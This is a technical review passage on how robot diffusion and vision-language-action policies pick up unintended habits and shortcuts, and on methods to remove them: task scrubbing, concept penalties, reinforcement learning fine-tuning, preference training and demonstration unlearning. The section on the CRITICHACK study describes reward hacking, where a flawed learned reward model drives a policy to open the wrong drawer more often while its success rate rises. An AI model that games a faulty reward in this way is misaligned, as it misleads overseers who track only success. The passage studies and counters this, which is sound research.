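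CUPID can help remove a fault only if the rollouts reveal it. If Agia and colleagues had tested the bookshelf policy only with single books in front of the white background, the horizontal pull would have succeeded, and nothing would have led CUPID to remove it. Gerigk and colleagues trained robots that succeeded in every familiar trial but followed a blue towel when the pairing changed. A developer would have to think of moving the towel before CUPID could trace those failures to particular demonstrations.

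An unwanted behaviour that doesn't reduce success is even harder to catch. A rollout earns the full return of 1 even if the arm pauses above the saucer before putting the cup down. A developer could instead give −1 to any rollout with a pause, since the formula works for any return. The ranking should then put demonstrations with pauses near the bottom. Agia and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help if the operator paused in all 50 demonstrations, because there would be none without a pause to keep.

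### Showing the robot what matters

If developers can't collect better data, they can change how the policy learns from the data they have. Weight merging weakens everything fine-tuning added, including the behaviours developers want, so a more selective method would be better.

One option is to ask operators which objects matter. In the system of Dai and colleagues, operators attach small printed markers to the relevant objects and describe what they are doing, for example "pick up the cup". The camera tracks the markers, and a segmentation model finds the objects they mentioned. A program then blacks out everything else in the image. An encoder network learns from these masked images, and part of its output has to match the markers' positions.

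Nobody should have to attach markers every time the robot makes coffee. The researchers therefore train a second encoder $c$ to produce the same features from the full image $y$:

$$\min_c\ \sum\lVert f(y')-c(y)\rVert^2$$

The finished robot uses only $c$ and needs no markers or descriptions. In a coffee-making test, users took less than 15 seconds to put the markers on.

In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a red block from a cluttered table. The 120 demonstrations showed the block only on the left or the right. When the block was in the middle, the robot trained with the new method picked it up almost every time, while robots trained with the five other methods succeeded in less than 20% of trials. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its training also used extra images of random scenes labelled with the block's position. The policy wasn't a diffusion policy,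 but the method's encoder could presumably supply features to one.

Developers can also withhold a whole input from the policy. Zhao and colleagues removed the gripper's position readings, which allowed a diffusion policy to cope with new table heights in their experiments. Gerigk and colleagues describe a method that withholds the wrist camera's image whenever the gripper is closed. But the robot may need the missing input for something else, as one policy needed its position readings to grasp objects.

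Both approaches require someone to know which inputs are irrelevant. They also affect only what the policy observes, so a robot that sees only the cup and saucer can still learn to pause between them.

### Training the policy to rely less on the scene

Gerigk and colleagues discourage shortcuts without asking anyone to mark the images. Their method, called task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the policy's visual features. The training loss is

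$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its importance. The classifier learns to reduce this error. When the error signal reaches the vision part of the policy, the program reverses its sign, so that part learns to increase the error. The visual features that reveal the task keep changing as a result, and the written instruction becomes the more dependable guide.

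They tested this on the two Libero tasks in which the camera angle gives away the position of the bowl:

| Policy | Success with swapped cameras | Followed the camera when swapped | Success with original cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

Task scrubbing worked well for π0 and SmolVLA. For π0.5 it worked in only two of three training runs, and the policy became worse at the original task. On the real robot with the blue towel, the version of SmolVLA with the older backbone followed the visual cues in every swapped trial without task scrubbing, and carried out the instruction in every one with it.

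After training, the policy's internal features still contained information about the towel, since a new classifier could predict the task from them, but the policy had come to rely more on the instruction. Further fine-tuning on data with the same correlation might bring the shortcut back, although the researchers did not test this.

A simpler remedy, penalising attention to the image, did not work for the larger policies. π0 still followed the camera in 68% of swapped trials. The attention a network gives an input is a poor measure of how much that input affects its actions.

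For task scrubbing, the right value of $w$ ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the policy and the setting, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by testing with swapped cues. A developer who doesn't know which cue to swap can't tune $w$ this way. The method also needs at least two tasks, and the researchers tested it only on pairs of tasks. If all 50 demonstrations show a cup going onto a saucer, the classifier has no second task to distinguish, so the policy can still steer by the napkin.

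Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train a separate representation of the task before they train the policy. They take short video clips of robots and alter the viewpoint, appearance, camera settings or image quality. One encoder learns to give a clip the same code however it looks. A second encoder learns to give different clips the same code if they share the same visual conditions. Both minimise a loss of the form

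$$-\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the code for a clip, $z_i^+$ is the code for its match, the sum runs over the matches of all clips in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when a clip's code is more similar to the code for its own match than to the codes for the other clips' matches. An extra penalty discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

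The policy then has to predict the first encoder's code for the next few video frames, and uses this prediction to choose its actions. If the predicted code contains little about the camera angle, the policy has less opportunity to use the angle to choose a task. In a similar test with swapped cameras, an ordinary policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. The new policy succeeded in 58% of trials and scored 0.05.

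Kim and colleagues also tested the new policy on four kinds of visual change in an altered version of Libero, where it succeeded in 69.1% of rollouts on average. A policy with the same architecture and the same altered clips, but without the special training, managed 38.2%, so altering the images was not enough by itself. A strong existing policy did better than the new one under new lighting (76.8% against 69.4%) and new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%), but after the camera moved it succeeded in only 10.4% of rollouts, compared with 68.4% for the new policy.

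The encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of change that its designers thought of. It would probably also preserve the operator's pause. Two copies of a clip with different backgrounds contain the same pause, so training encourages the encoder to treat the pause as part of the task.

### Naming the unwanted concept

All these methods keep out whatever fits a general category, such as "anything that changes with the camera". Coffee, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2025, lets the developer name one particular thing to keep out. They designed it for models that generate images from text and tested it only on those. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an image generator on ten pictures of a person who wears sunglasses in all of them. The model may learn that "person" means a person with sunglasses. To prevent this, the developer writes "sunglasses" before training starts, and Coffee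 penalises any change in how closely "person" and "sunglasses" are related.

The text encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt, turns each phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $v_0$ be the embedding of "person" before fine-tuning, $v$ its embedding now, and $v_m$ the original embedding of "sunglasses". The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\,\Big|\cos(v_0,v_m)-\cos(v,v_m)\Big|$$

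The first term is the usual denoising loss. If the cosine similarity between the two words starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.35, the second term adds $0.15\lambda$ to the loss. Zeng and colleagues found that $\lambda=1$ worked best for all their concepts. A larger value suppressed the unwanted concept more strongly but made the model worse at learning the rest of the pictures.

They tested eight pairs, each with an innocent prompt and an unwanted concept. The unwanted concepts were a rifle, a camera, sunglasses, a plastic bag, a car, smoking, wine and pork. For each pair they fine-tuned a model on ten artificial pictures that contained both. They then generated 16 new pictures from the innocent prompt and measured how similar these were to the name of the unwanted concept:

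| Method | Average similarity to the unwanted concept |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.047 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.118 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then asking for pictures "without" the concept | 0.122 |
| IMMA, which prepares the model beforehand to resist the concept | 0.089 |
| Coffee | 0.059 |

Coffee prevented about five sixths of the increase that ordinary fine-tuning caused. A standard measure of image quality fell slightly, from 2.354 to 2.154. IMMA did better than Coffee on two of the eight concepts, camera and smoking. Asking for a picture without sunglasses after training did not help, so the model has to avoid learning the association during training.

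The measure relies on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rather than on a count of how many pictures contain sunglasses. The text encoder that Coffee trains is also a CLIP encoder, so some of the improvement could reflect this connection, although the example pictures in the paper do show the unwanted objects disappearing.

### What a robot version would need

Coffee's approach would carry over to robots fairly easily for visible objects, since a developer can write "blue napkin". Habits of motion are often hard to put into words. For example, an operator may turn the wrist slightly before letting go, or follow a curved path because a lamp once stood in the way. Even the word "pause" may have little connection with the numbers the action module uses to stop the arm. The neurons for "fast" and "slow" that Häon and colleagues found suggest that a few words do have such a connection.

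Developers could describe a habit with examples instead of words. Suppose they have some recordings with the pause and some without it. The average difference between the policy's internal activations on the two sets gives a direction $d$. By analogy with Coffee, training could then penalise any change along that direction:

$$\lambda\,\big|\,d^\top\big(h_\theta(o)-h_0(o)\big)\big|$$

where $h_0(o)$ and $h_\theta(o)$ are the activations for observation $o$ before and during fine-tuning. This is only a sketch, and Zeng and colleagues tested nothing like it. If the laboratory had plenty of recordings without the pause, it could simply train on those. The penalty would be useful mainly when the clean examples are few or come from another task.

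A robot version would also have to cover more of the network. Zeng and colleagues trained only the text encoder and froze everything else, so the model could learn about sunglasses only by changing its prompt embeddings. Fine-tuning a robot policy usually changes the action module as well, so the policy could learn the pause there without changing the embedding of "put the cup on the saucer". A diffusion policy that takes no written instruction has no such embedding to protect.

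Coffee failed when the unwanted concept filled most of the picture. With the prompt "animal" and the unwanted concept "tiger", the training pictures influenced the model more than the penalty did, and it learned to draw tigers. An operator's slow pace would probably cause the same problem, because it affects every moment of every demonstration. The pause above the saucer takes up only one second in ten, so it is more like the sunglasses. But the arm has to slow down at that point anyway to put the cup down, and a penalty on stopping there could easily teach it to drop the cup.

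## Does reinforcement learning remove unintended behaviours or add new ones?

Reinforcement learning can do both. It tends to remove behaviours that lower the reward, such as an unreliable strategy, but a habit that doesn't lower the reward can remain. When the reward comes from a model that fails to detect a certain mistake, training can turn that mistake from an occasional one into a common one. In one experiment, a robot learned to open both the requested drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

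### Why the probability of an action matters

Behaviour cloning can only bring a policy closer to its demonstrations, even if they are clumsy. Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations because it makes actions that scored well in practice more likely.

To make an action more likely, the training program has to know how its probability depends on the network's weights. This is easy for a policy that outputs one movement and adds a little random noise, because the probability follows a bell curve around that movement. A diffusion policy has no such formula. Many different denoising paths can end in the same action chunk $A^0$, and its probability adds up all of them:

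$$\pi_\theta(A^0\mid o)=\int p(A^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,o)\;dA^1\cdots dA^K$$

For a chunk of 112 numbers and ten denoising steps, this is an integral over 1,120 variables.

### DPPO treats each denoising step as a decision

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, avoided the integral with a method called DPPO. They treat every denoising step as a separate decision. A single step does have a simple probability, because the network predicts a centre $\mu_\theta$ and the program draws the next, slightly cleaner chunk from a bell curve of known width $\sigma_k$ around it:

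$$\log p_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,o)=-\frac{\lVert A^{k-1}-\mu_\theta(A^k,o,k)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}+\text{constant}$$

Suppose the chunk is a single number, the centre is 0.50, the width is 0.1 and the program draws 0.55. Training moves the centre towards 0.55 if the rollout goes better than expected, and away from it if the rollout goes worse. The reward arrives only after the last denoising step, when the robot acts, but it affects the update for every denoising step that led to the action.

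Earlier researchers had expected this to be inefficient, since a rollout with 50 chunks and ten denoising steps per chunk contains 500 decisions. Ren and colleagues made it practical by limiting how far each update could change the policy, often training only the last few denoising steps, and keeping $\sigma_k$ large enough that the robot continued to try new movements. In simulation, their policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on a difficult two-armed transport task. Another policy, trained on 50 human demonstrations of attaching a table leg and then fine-tuned in simulation, succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real robot.

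A simpler policy that added noise only to its final action reached 88% in the same simulation but failed all 20 real trials, apparently because its movements were jerky. Both policies had trained on the same correct measure of task completion. Jerky movements did not lower the reward in simulation, so training did not discourage them.

DPPO probably did better because it explores close to the demonstrated movements. Each denoising step adds some noise but also pulls the chunk back towards those movements. In a test with obstacles, the policy tried many paths near the demonstrated ones, while the simpler policy's variations had less structure. Ren and colleagues caution that staying close to the demonstrations may be a disadvantage when the robot needs to find quite different behaviour.

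Later methods make better use of each reward. DPPO gives all the denoising steps behind an action the same credit, apart from a fixed weighting. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to estimate the value $V_k$ of a partly denoised chunk. Each step then gets credit for the change in value it made, $V_{k+1}-V_k$, with steps counted from noise to action. On a simulated lamp-assembly task, DIA succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 35% for DPPO. Its policies also moved further from their pretrained behaviour and combined demonstrated subtasks in sequences that the other methods did not find. That freedom could help a policy drop an operator's habits, but it also gives the policy more room to exploit a faulty reward.

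*MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon and colleagues, 2026) plans good movements inside a learned model of the environment and trains the diffusion policy to imitate them, rather than applying reinforcement learning to the policy. A learned reward model scores the plans, so errors in that model can still reach the policy.

### DSRL chooses the starting noise

DSRL, from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), does not change the policy's weights. Many diffusion and flow policies involve no randomness after the initial noise, so the same observation $o$ and starting noise $w$ always produce the same action chunk, $a=\pi(o,w)$. DSRL therefore trains a small second network to choose $w$ instead of drawing it at random.

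In the example of the robot and the post, a positive starting number sent the robot right and a negative one sent it left. If the right-hand route often fails because of a loose cable on the floor, the small network can learn to supply negative numbers. DSRL needs no access to the large policy's weights, so a laboratory could use it with a commercial policy that can only be queried over the internet.

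Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on ten demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials before DSRL and 9 of 10 after about 40 practice rollouts. Steering π0 with DSRL raised its success at switching on a toaster from 5 to 18 of 20 trials, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 to 19 of 20.

They then tested whether demonstration quality limits the method. For a simulated can-moving task, they trained separate policies on data from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. The policy trained on inexperienced operators' data started out worse but soon caught up with the others. Reinforcement learning can therefore undo much of the harm that clumsy demonstrations do to a policy's success rate, as long as the policy sometimes does the task correctly.

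### What each method can change

Suppose some of the cup operators slid the cup and others lifted it, and sliding often fails. DPPO can make sliding less likely, and DSRL can choose starting noise that leads to lifting. But if all the operators paused above the saucer, almost every starting noise probably leads to a pause, so DSRL has few alternatives to choose from. DPPO can change the policy itself, so it could gradually shorten the pause, provided that some rollouts happen to pause for less time and the reward favours them.

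Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *OGPO*. Like DPPO, their own method updates the whole policy, but it trains several *critics*, networks that predict the future reward of an action. The program can then score many candidate chunks for one observation without moving the robot. On two simulated tasks, DPPO took about ten times as long as their method to reach the same success rates. DSRL did poorly when the original policy rarely produced good actions and on tasks that required high precision. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DSRL, since Patil and colleagues think using it with a flow policy made it less stable.

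Their method can produce actions quite unlike the demonstrations, which also makes it easier to exploit errors in the critics. When the critics evaluated actions from camera images, the basic version failed to improve the policy on a simulated task. A more cautious version changes the policy only where all the critics rate an action as better than average, or all rate it as worse. This made training much more stable.

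Even a correct reward can encourage haste. Developers often subtract one point for every step until the task is complete, so a policy can raise its score by dropping pauses. Suppose failed rollouts end after 300 steps. A careful policy that takes 100 steps and succeeds 95% of the time scores $-(0.95\times100+0.05\times300)=-110$ on average. A hasty one that takes 80 steps and succeeds only 88% of the time scores $-106.4$, which is higher, so training favours haste. Patil and colleagues saw a similar conflict between speed and success in practice. Successful rollouts quickly became shorter, while the success rate levelled off on one task and fluctuated on another.

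### More success and more wrong drawers

The most detailed evidence of reinforcement learning spreading an unintended behaviour comes from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of a rollout and the written instruction. Training used DPPO's approach for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts each.

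The researchers checked the results using the drawers' exact positions in the simulator, which Robometer did not receive. A rollout succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out without completing the task. Over 512 tests, Robometer training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, and both rose in all five training runs.

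As a control, they trained the same starting policy in the same way but rewarded it for how far the middle drawer really opened. They also repeated the experiment with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and ran some of the trained policies on a real arm in front of a matching cabinet:

| Training reward | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
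|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

The first two kinds of training differed only in the reward, so Robometer caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Three further training runs with each of these rewards gave similar results. Each robot figure comes from 120 trials. The rise in success on the robot could be chance, but the gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and true completion is too large to be chance.

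The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one rollout in seven, so training did not have to create the behaviour. A second experiment began with a policy that had already had some training on learned rewards, and the researchers compared its results on the same tests before and after further training. Across five runs, among the rollouts that had first failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

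### Why the usual checks passed

Developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures, and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Both checks passed here. On the starting policy's rollouts, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure is an average over two kinds of failure. In most failures the robot achieved very little, and Robometer scored a success above one of these 91.4% of the time. Against a wrong-drawer failure, the figure was only 53.9%. Since 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, the easy comparisons dominate:

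$$\frac{72}{424}\times0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times0.914\approx0.850$$

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task the robot was doing, but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored rollouts from several policies with the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle one still scored higher, at 0.747 against 0.602.

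The success rate rose because training replaced failed rollouts with both kinds of drawer opening. A developer who tracked only this rate would have seen steady improvement and no sign of a problem.

### A rule for what becomes more common

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the starting policy. In the ideal case, the share of each outcome changes as follows:

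$$\text{new share}\ \propto\ \text{old share}\times e^{\,\text{reward}/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so a larger change. The starting policy's actual shares were 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong drawers and 68.7% other failures. If their rewards were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and $\beta=0.5$, the first two shares would be multiplied by $e^{1.2}\approx3.32$ and the third by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, giving 57.1, 46.8 and 83.9. Dividing by their total of 187.8 gives new shares of about 30%, 25% and 45%.

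Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common. The failures increase because they earn more reward than the average rollout, even though they never earn more than successes. If wrong-drawer failures earned 0.1 like the other failures, the same calculation would give 36%, 11% and 53%, so the mistake would become rarer.

The rule only redistributes outcomes that the starting policy already produces, while real training can also create new ones, but its predictions were still good. Using Robometer's actual scores and its average gain over eight training runs, the rule predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2.

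Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from one of the two positions. Under the rule, wrong stacks should therefore increase only when the wrong cube stood in the favoured position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the two other arrangements tested, they fell from 18% to zero.

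In the experiment with the previously trained policy, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose throughout, so stopping early would have limited the increase in these failures but given up much of the gain in success.

Freezing the diffusion policy did not help either. In a setup similar to DSRL, the researchers trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the frozen policy. In one run, training with Robometer as the reward reduced successes from 12 to 4 of 64 and increased wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 54. Training on true task completion produced 54 successes and one wrong-drawer failure, so the frozen policy could do the task.

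Here the policy chose the wrong drawer almost every time because the highest-scoring rollouts were ones that used it. Under strong optimisation, a tiny advantage in reward is enough to cause this. With $\beta=0.01$, an extra reward of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of an outcome's share to its competitor's by $e^5\approx148$.

The rule also applies to copied habits that the reward ignores, which can become more common as the success rate rises. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and pauses in 80% of its successes but only 40% of its failures, so it pauses in 60% of all rollouts. If every success earns the same reward, the share of successes with a pause stays at 80%. Training that raises the success rate to 90% would then raise the share of rollouts with a pause to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.4=76\%$.

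### Putting the other drawer back

Because the rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, developers can check a reward before they train on it. They run the policy, label the outcomes and compare the average reward of wrong-drawer failures with the average of all rollouts. With Robometer, the failures averaged 0.61 and all rollouts averaged 0.32, which is a clear warning sign. If one mistake mainly competes with one alternative, as with the two cubes, developers should compare those two instead. The check was correct in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran with full training, including seven where they made the prediction in advance. It takes a few hundred rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

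Their repair changes the images that the reward model receives. After each rollout, the program restores the simulator state for each of the eight images, moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and renders the image again. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer where it started and the middle one still closed, so the robot gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer.

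With these images, wrong-drawer failures scored an average of 0.19, down from 0.61 and below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same results as training on true completion. On the real robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. In the bad arrangement of the cubes, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

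Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, was much worse. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 tests.

The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, although the trained policy can then run on a real robot. The instruction must also name everything the robot should move. If a robot must lift a lid to reach the sugar, but the instruction mentions only the sugar, the program would put the lid back in the images. The repair would also miss a robot that opens the right drawer violently, because the reset does not change the robot or the named drawer.

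### Training on human preferences

People can also supply the feedback themselves by watching two rollouts and choosing the better one. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, fine-tune diffusion policies on such choices without training a separate reward model. Like DPPO, their method multiplies the probabilities of the individual denoising steps. Let $\ell(A)$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to follow the denoising path that produced chunk $A$. For a chunk $A_w$ from the preferred rollout and a chunk $A_l$ from the other, the basic loss is

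$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A_w)-\ell(A_l)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss falls when training makes the preferred movement more likely relative to the rejected one.

People usually judge whole rollouts, so the method assumes, often wrongly, that every moment of the preferred rollout was better than the corresponding moment of the other. If the robot pauses and then puts a cup down safely in one rollout, but moves briskly and drops it in the other, a sensible person prefers the first. Training then reinforces the pause as well as the safe placement.

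People also make mistakes or disagree. If ten people compare the same two rollouts and three choose the wrong one, the loss is smallest when the model assigns a 70% probability to the better rollout, so the errors weaken the preference but do not reverse it. But usually only one person compares each pair, and a large network can fit a wrong label exactly.

To limit this, Vatsa and colleagues use each comparison to rule out policies that are inconsistent with it. Because a single wrong label could rule out the best policy, their method does this more cautiously and largely ignores labels that conflict with the rest. It does not require an estimate of how often people make mistakes. In their experiments on long manipulation tasks, it beat earlier methods and still performed well with 30% of the labels corrupted.

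That robustness applies to inconsistent labels. If most viewers like a slow approach because it looks careful, their labels agree, and the method has no basis for discarding them.

### Penalties for unsafe behaviour

Developers can include safety in the reward by subtracting points for dangerous behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for a diffusion policy that steers a mobile robot through homes. At each moment, the policy proposes 16 paths of 24 waypoints each. The training program scores them on a map made from the robot's depth camera and trains the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A path earns 10 points for reaching the goal. It loses up to 5 points in proportion to the share of it that lies inside an obstacle, and up to 1 more in proportion to the share that lies inside or too close to one. Smaller terms reward progress and discourage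 jerky paths.

In simulated homes that were not part of the training, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 58.7%, and the robot collided less often. The policy also worked on a real four-legged robot without further training. Sheng and colleagues updated only about 7% of the policy's parameters, to protect what it had learned in pretraining. They did not penalise the policy for departing from the original, and found that this improved performance. Leaving out the penalty is safer when the reward is calculated from a map than when it comes from a model like Robometer, which can give high scores to the wrong behaviour.

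A collision penalty lowers a path's score but does not rule the path out. If 3 of a path's 24 points lie inside a table, the two penalties together come to $5\times\frac{3}{24}+1\times\frac{3}{24}=0.75$ points. A path that cuts through the table and reaches the goal therefore scores far higher than a safe path that stops just short of it. Larger penalties would reduce this risk but might make the robot too cautious to pass through a doorway. A separate safety filter that blocks dangerous actions while the robot is running would avoid this trade-off.

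The penalty also depends on what the camera can see. If a chair hides a table leg, the leg may be missing from the map, in which case a path that runs into it receives no penalty.

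## Can an unintended behaviour be removed from a trained policy?

Developers can often stop a robot from showing a known fault, but no editing method has yet made a policy equivalent to one that never learned the fault. In one experiment, an edited regression policy succeeded in 18 of 20 robot trials, although a simple check could still identify the bad demonstrations it had learned from. The evidence for diffusion policies is mixed, since one method changed their behaviour on real robots and another changed the loss but not the actions.

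### Ways to change the policy

Suppose the laboratory finds that in 12 of the 50 cup demonstrations the operator let go of the cup too far to the left, and that the robot now sometimes does the same. Influence scores like CUPID's may have helped to find the 12. The laboratory then has five main options:

- *Retrain without the bad demonstrations.* It starts again from the pretrained policy and uses only the other 38. This requires the original data and repeats the cost of training.
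- *Fine-tune on clean demonstrations.* It trains the faulty policy a little longer on the 38, in the hope that the bad release fades.
- *Raise the loss on the bad demonstrations.* This method, called gradient ascent, makes the policy worse at predicting the 12 bad recordings.
- *Redirect the policy.* It finds the moments where the bad demonstrations go wrong and trains the policy to do what the clean ones did in similar situations.
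- *Edit internal features.* It finds activations that accompany the fault and trains the policy to produce them less.

Gradient ascent usually includes some protection for good behaviour, so training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{bad}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to push the policy away from the bad data. The second term favours any action that differs from the bad one. If the operator released the cup 4 cm to the left of the saucer, releasing it 10 cm to the left satisfies this term better than releasing it over the centre.

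If the operator paused above the saucer in all 50 recordings, the laboratory has no example without the pause to retrain on, fine-tune on or redirect the policy towards. It would have to record new demonstrations or cut the pauses out of the old ones.

### Thirty bad demonstrations out of 130

In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the first four options on a real task. They recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target, including 30 in which the arm releases the cup in the wrong place and knocks the target over. They trained three kinds of policy on all 130: the regression policy ACT, a diffusion policy, and π0.5 with LoRA. They then edited each policy and compared it with policies retrained on the 100 clean demonstrations.

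Their *behaviour* measure is the distance between the actions of an edited policy and a retrained one when both receive the same recorded observations. Two policies retrained with different random seeds also differ a little, and the average distance between them serves as a floor. If $d_0$ is the distance before editing and $d$ the distance after it, the edit has closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{d_0-d}{d_0-d_{\text{floor}}}$$

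For ACT, at the moments where the bad demonstrations go wrong, redirection lowered $d_0$ from 3.99 to 3.45. The floor was 1.81, so redirection closed about 25% of the gap. This figure counts only the 25 actions that the robot executes from each chunk. Across all 50 predicted actions, redirection closed 75% of the gap.

Li and colleagues' *evidence* measure is how easily an auditor can detect that the policy trained on the 30 bad demonstrations. The auditor calculates the policy's loss on these and on comparable recordings not used in its training. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen removed demonstration has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unused recording. A score of 1 means perfect detection, and guessing gives 0.5. The retrained ACT policies averaged 0.639 instead of 0.5, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small number of recordings.

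The detection score depends only on the order of the losses, so a second measure compares their size. It is the policy's loss on the removed demonstrations divided by the retrained policies' loss on them. A ratio below 1 suggests that the policy still retains information from the demonstrations. A ratio well above 1 means that it predicts them worse than a policy that was never trained on them, which is itself a sign of editing.

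### Good robot trials, detectable data

The team ran 20 robot trials with each version of ACT and π0.5, using the same 20 cup positions every time, and judged the results from shuffled, anonymous videos:

| Version | ACT: successes | ACT: detection score | π0.5: successes | π0.5: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 | 5 of 20 | 1.000 | 2 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 of 20 | 0.533–0.997, depending on training length | 8 of 20 | 1.000 |
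| Fine-tuned on clean data | 9 of 20 | 1.000 | 18 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Redirected | 18 of 20 | 1.000 | 17 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on the clean 100 | 20 of 20 | 0.639 | 19 of 20 | 0.558 |

Redirection removed the taught mistake from both policies. The unedited π0.5 failed 18 times, 17 of them with the sway-and-knock movement from the bad demonstrations. The redirected version failed three times, always by dropping the cup short of the target. But the auditor could still identify the removed data perfectly. The team tested each version in a separate block, so changes in the robot or the room between blocks may explain some of the smaller differences.

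Clean fine-tuning worked for π0.5 but helped ACT much less. It moved π0.5's actions only 4.6% of the way towards those of a retrained policy, yet the number of successful trials rose from 2 to 18. A small change may be enough because the task depends heavily on where the arm releases the cup. The unedited π0.5 typically released the cup with its base turned to 11.3°, compared with 13.8° for the fine-tuned version and 15.1° for the retrained one.

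With ACT, enough gradient ascent lowered the detection score to the level of the retrained policies, but it also moved the actions further from theirs. After 400 steps, the gap in actions had grown by 182%, and the loss on the removed data was 1.83 times that of the retrained policies. Results also varied with the random seed. For two other ACT policies trained the same way, the loss ratios were 0.91 and 1.19, and the auditor could still detect the data fairly well.

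Li and colleagues also checked whether any edited ACT policy could pass for a retrained one on all the measures together. They retrained 19 policies and calculated

$$p=\frac{1+n}{19+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of retrained policies at least as unusual as the edited one. For every edit $n$ was zero, so $p$ was 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 policies.

A method can also get a good detection score by ruining the policy. In a simulated can-moving task with ordinary behaviour-cloning policies, the team compared 14 methods, and only redirection raised the success rate. One of the others almost exactly matched the detection score of retrained policies, but the edited policy could no longer do the task.

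### A better loss with the same actions

The diffusion policy was not tested on a robot, so its results come from recorded observations. After 200 steps, clean fine-tuning had closed 0.19% of the gap in loss. Gradient ascent had closed 32 times as much, or roughly 6%, but the policy's actions had not changed at all. After 500 steps, the policy's detection score had fallen from 0.780 to 0.560, close to the 0.534 of retrained policies, but its loss on the removed data was 1.52 times theirs.

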